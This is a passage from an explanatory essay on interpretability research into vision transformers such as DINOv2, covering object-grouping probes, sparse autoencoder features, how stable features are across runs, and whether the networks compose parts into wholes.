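When they instead used the human outlines to give every patch the average component for its object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0, while the score for kinds of object fell slightly, to 43.6.

These results suggest that the grouping information matters to the network's performance, but they don't isolate its effect. Li and colleagues assume that an activation separates neatly into a grouping component and everything else. If the shuffled component also carried information about categories or textures, losing that information could explain some of the damage. They also don't claim to have shown that grouping improves performance on other tasks.

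### Grouping nearby patches

A probe can score well by linking patches that are close together, because neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by a single researcher, measured how the result depends on the distance d between two patches of one object. The probability that the probe links them roughly followed

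P(d) = a × e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability on one set of photographs fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted range λ was about 5.5 patches, and the floor c was about 0.43. On another set of photographs, the probe correctly linked 97.5% of pairs on objects covering 2 to 4 patches, but only 61.6% on objects covering 64 or more.

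The probability levels off instead of falling to zero, so proximity doesn't explain all of it. Singal attributes the remainder mainly to category. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. A simple comparison of patch similarity showed about half that gap. Telling two dogs apart is therefore among the hardest cases for these networks.

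Occlusion, which worried Humphreys, made a difference of only about one point when Singal compared objects of equal size. The probe also linked a mug's handle to the mug as readily as it linked two patches within the mug. We would expect this if the handle contributed to a mug feature, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate handle feature or computes the mug feature from it. Building some wholes from parts requires grouping the right patches, but a network could group them correctly and still recognise mugs by their glaze.

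### When the whole is not the sum

Purushottamdas and colleagues tested a different kind of composition in two transformers trained with labels. They split each photograph into a coarse version and three images of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail, which add up exactly to the original. If E gives the network's activations for an image, the strictest version of the test asks whether

E(photograph) = E(coarse) + E(horizontal) + E(vertical) + E(diagonal)

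This equation failed, but a learned weighting of the four terms came much closer, and Purushottamdas and colleagues conclude that the last layer is approximately compositional. However, they trained the weights to reproduce the network's classification of the original photograph, and a weighting that relied mostly on the coarse version could do fairly well because the two images look so similar.

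Failing the strict test is little evidence for or against part-whole composition. The car unit C also fails it, as will most features that depend on a combination of parts, because simple addition leaves out that dependence.

### A dictionary of 32,000 features

To see what DINOv2 represents, Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations for about 1.4 million images. The autoencoder has a dictionary of 32,000 directions and reconstructs the activation for each image patch from at most eight of them. These reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

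They then looked at which features different tasks use. For each task they took a readout, a weighted sum of the activations, and multiplied each feature's average activity by the weight the readout gives it. The results differed a lot between tasks:

| Task | Features with large contributions |
|---|---|
| Classifying the image | Objects, parts of objects, and "Elsewhere" features |
| Outlining objects | Borders, such as the edges of ears, limbs and towers |
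| Estimating distance | Perspective lines, shadows, and abrupt changes in fineness of detail |

Classification used the widest range of features. The 50 most important features for outlining all followed borders. To sort the features used to estimate distance, Fel and colleagues altered images to weaken one clue at a time, for example by blurring away shadows, and checked which features changed. Three groups stood out, although some features responded to several clues.

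One of the "Elsewhere" features is active almost everywhere in a photograph of a rabbit except on the rabbit. Removing the rabbit deactivates the feature, so it isn't a background detector. It roughly represents the presence of a rabbit elsewhere in the image. Network Dissection might well label it "grass", because it is active on the grass. Such a feature is possible because attention lets a patch of grass receive information about a rabbit on the other side of the image.

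Hundreds of other features are active only in the registers, which are four of the extra lists that belong to no patch. These features respond to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting or distortion from a wide-angle lens. Three features are active across the whole dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. So the dictionary contains features for parts and objects, but also many that have no obvious place in a hierarchy from edges to objects.

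### Features without a word

"Elsewhere" features fit Humphreys's description if it is not read too strictly. He asked only that the representations not correspond "in some reasonably natural way" to existing linguistic concepts, and no language is likely to have a word for "not the rabbit, given that there is a rabbit". If any phrase made of ordinary words counted as an existing concept, no feature could meet all his conditions, because people state their interpretations in words.

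High-low frequency detectors also qualify, since nobody outlining objects in photographs would think to label abrupt changes in fineness of detail. DINOv2 has features for such changes. These seem to be high-low frequency detectors, and Fel and colleagues cite the work on those detectors when describing them.

Other candidates are closer to ordinary language. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports features for the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers. "Barber" is an ordinary word, so the barber feature is surprising only because nobody taught it to the network. These are selected examples, and neither paper gives the share of features that lack a natural name. Researchers may also miss such features in the image collection, since they most easily notice patterns they can describe.

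### Adding mixtures together

*Into the Rabbit Hull* also proposes an account of how DINOv2's features combine. Many features in the dictionary cluster together, and some point in opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. If features were simply nearly perpendicular directions, the dictionary should spread them out. Activations within a single image also change smoothly from patch to patch, even with position information removed.

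Fel and colleagues suggest that each activation is a sum of mixtures. One mixture might place a patch among animals, close to "rabbit", a second among colours, close to "brown", and a third among textures, close to "fluffy". They call these reference points archetypes. If aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i, the activation is

x = sum over a few groups i of (zᵢ₁aᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂aᵢ₂ + …)

where the z in each group are not negative and add up to 1. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the mathematical name for adding sets of points in this way.

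Fel and colleagues argue in part that attention produces sums of mixtures, since each head computes a weighted average and the layer adds up the heads' results. This is true for any weights, including random ones, so it can't show what training has achieved. The values that a head averages also change with every image, whereas archetypes are supposed to be fixed landmarks. The measurements are more informative. With about ten archetypes per image, mixtures reproduced the activations as well as a sparse autoencoder did. Fel and colleagues present this evidence as preliminary and say that other hypotheses might also explain it.

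If they are right, DINOv2 is compositional in a way that resembles language more than the assembly of parts. The formula describes something like the phrase "fluffy brown rabbit". Brown and fluffy are attributes of the rabbit, not pieces of it, and they can be added in any order. Humphreys might have accepted this as a form of composition, since his comments were about whether the compositionality of language carries over to images. But part-whole composition also depends on how the parts are arranged, which the formula doesn't capture.

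The hypothesis also implies that one layer's activations alone, even if recorded perfectly, don't determine the groups. For example, a number that can lie anywhere from 0 to 2 could be the sum of two numbers that each range from 0 to 1, or of one that ranges from 0 to 0.5 and another that ranges from 0 to 1.5. Fel and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to use the attention weights and earlier layers to recover the groups.

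### Whether repeated runs find the same features

*Archetypal SAE* tested whether sparse autoencoders find the same features each time they are trained, which a stable interpretation requires. It trained them four times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random starting point. For each pair of runs, it matched the features one to one so that their directions agreed as closely as possible, then averaged the agreement. A score of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

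| Method | Agreement between runs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a sparsity penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Autoencoder with a fixed number of active features | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 0.93 | 89.3% |

In one case, the second most important feature for rabbits had no good counterpart in another run. Fel and colleagues interpret a score around 0.5 to mean that roughly half the features return and half are new. The average alone doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if every feature returned at an angle of nearly 60 degrees from its earlier direction.

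The archetypal autoencoder is much more stable because it keeps each feature close to real activations. It groups the activations into 32,000 clusters, then builds every feature as a weighted average of the cluster centres, with a small correction. The centres stay fixed during training, and in the published pseudocode each feature starts at a particular centre. If repeated runs use the same centres, much of their agreement comes from the design, so high agreement is weak evidence that DINOv2 itself has these features.

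A test with known answers provides better support. Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of collages, each image showing four objects from a fixed list, and checked whether single features indicated which objects were present. For DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal method was correct 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary method with the same limit on active features. All the objects had familiar names, so the test doesn't show whether the method is equally reliable for features that have no familiar name. The same doubt applies to the dictionary of 32,000 features, which comes from an archetypal autoencoder.

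### Stable regions and unstable directions

Different runs can find the same larger structure even when their individual features don't match. For example, if a network uses a plane of directions to represent curves, one run might find directions at 0 and 90 degrees in that plane, and another might find directions at 45 and 135 degrees. The cosine similarity between a direction from one run and a direction from the other is then at most 0.71, although both runs have found the same plane.

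Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and make predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, but they reflected small subspaces that recurred in every run, and each run divided these subspaces into different directions. If the same is true of DINOv2, a stable interpretation should describe the plane rather than the individual directions in it. Researchers found an interpretation of this kind in InceptionV1, a single curve feature with an adjustable orientation.

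The share of stable features also depends on how many features the researcher allows to be active at a time. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features would reappear in other runs, so researchers may be able to discard doubtful ones without repeating the training.

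Even a feature that appears in every run may be hard to interpret. DINOv2 scored lowest of the six networks in Colin and colleagues' clicking task.

### What different networks share

Features that appear in differently trained networks are less likely to be accidents of one training run. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary for the last layers of three networks, including a network trained with captions, a transformer trained with category labels, and DINOv2. At each training step, they encoded the activations of one network as a short list of active features and used that list to reconstruct the activations of all three.

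The shared features included colours, curves, animals' haunches and the faces of people in crowds. Features shared by all three networks also tended to be more important for reconstructing their activations. DINOv2 was trained without labels or captions, so its features for haunches can't depend on them. But the method favours features that work for all three networks, so it may be biased towards finding shared ones. Thasarathan and colleagues also report evidence that DINOv2 has features the other two lack.

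This makes Humphreys's case harder to find. The evidence for stability is strongest for the shared features, and the published examples mostly have ordinary names. Features found only in DINOv2 are a more natural place to look for unfamiliar concepts, but agreement between networks can't be used as evidence that those features are stable.

Features for abrupt changes in fineness of detail may avoid this dilemma. They have no common name, but people can explain them, and similar ones appear in InceptionV1 and DINOv2 even though the networks differ in design and training. Features with similar descriptions may still respond to different photographs, which researchers could check directly. None of these studies shows how DINOv2 computes the feature. To establish composition, researchers would have to trace it back to features for fine detail and for smoothness, and show that it stops responding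 when fine detail and smoothness swap places in the image.
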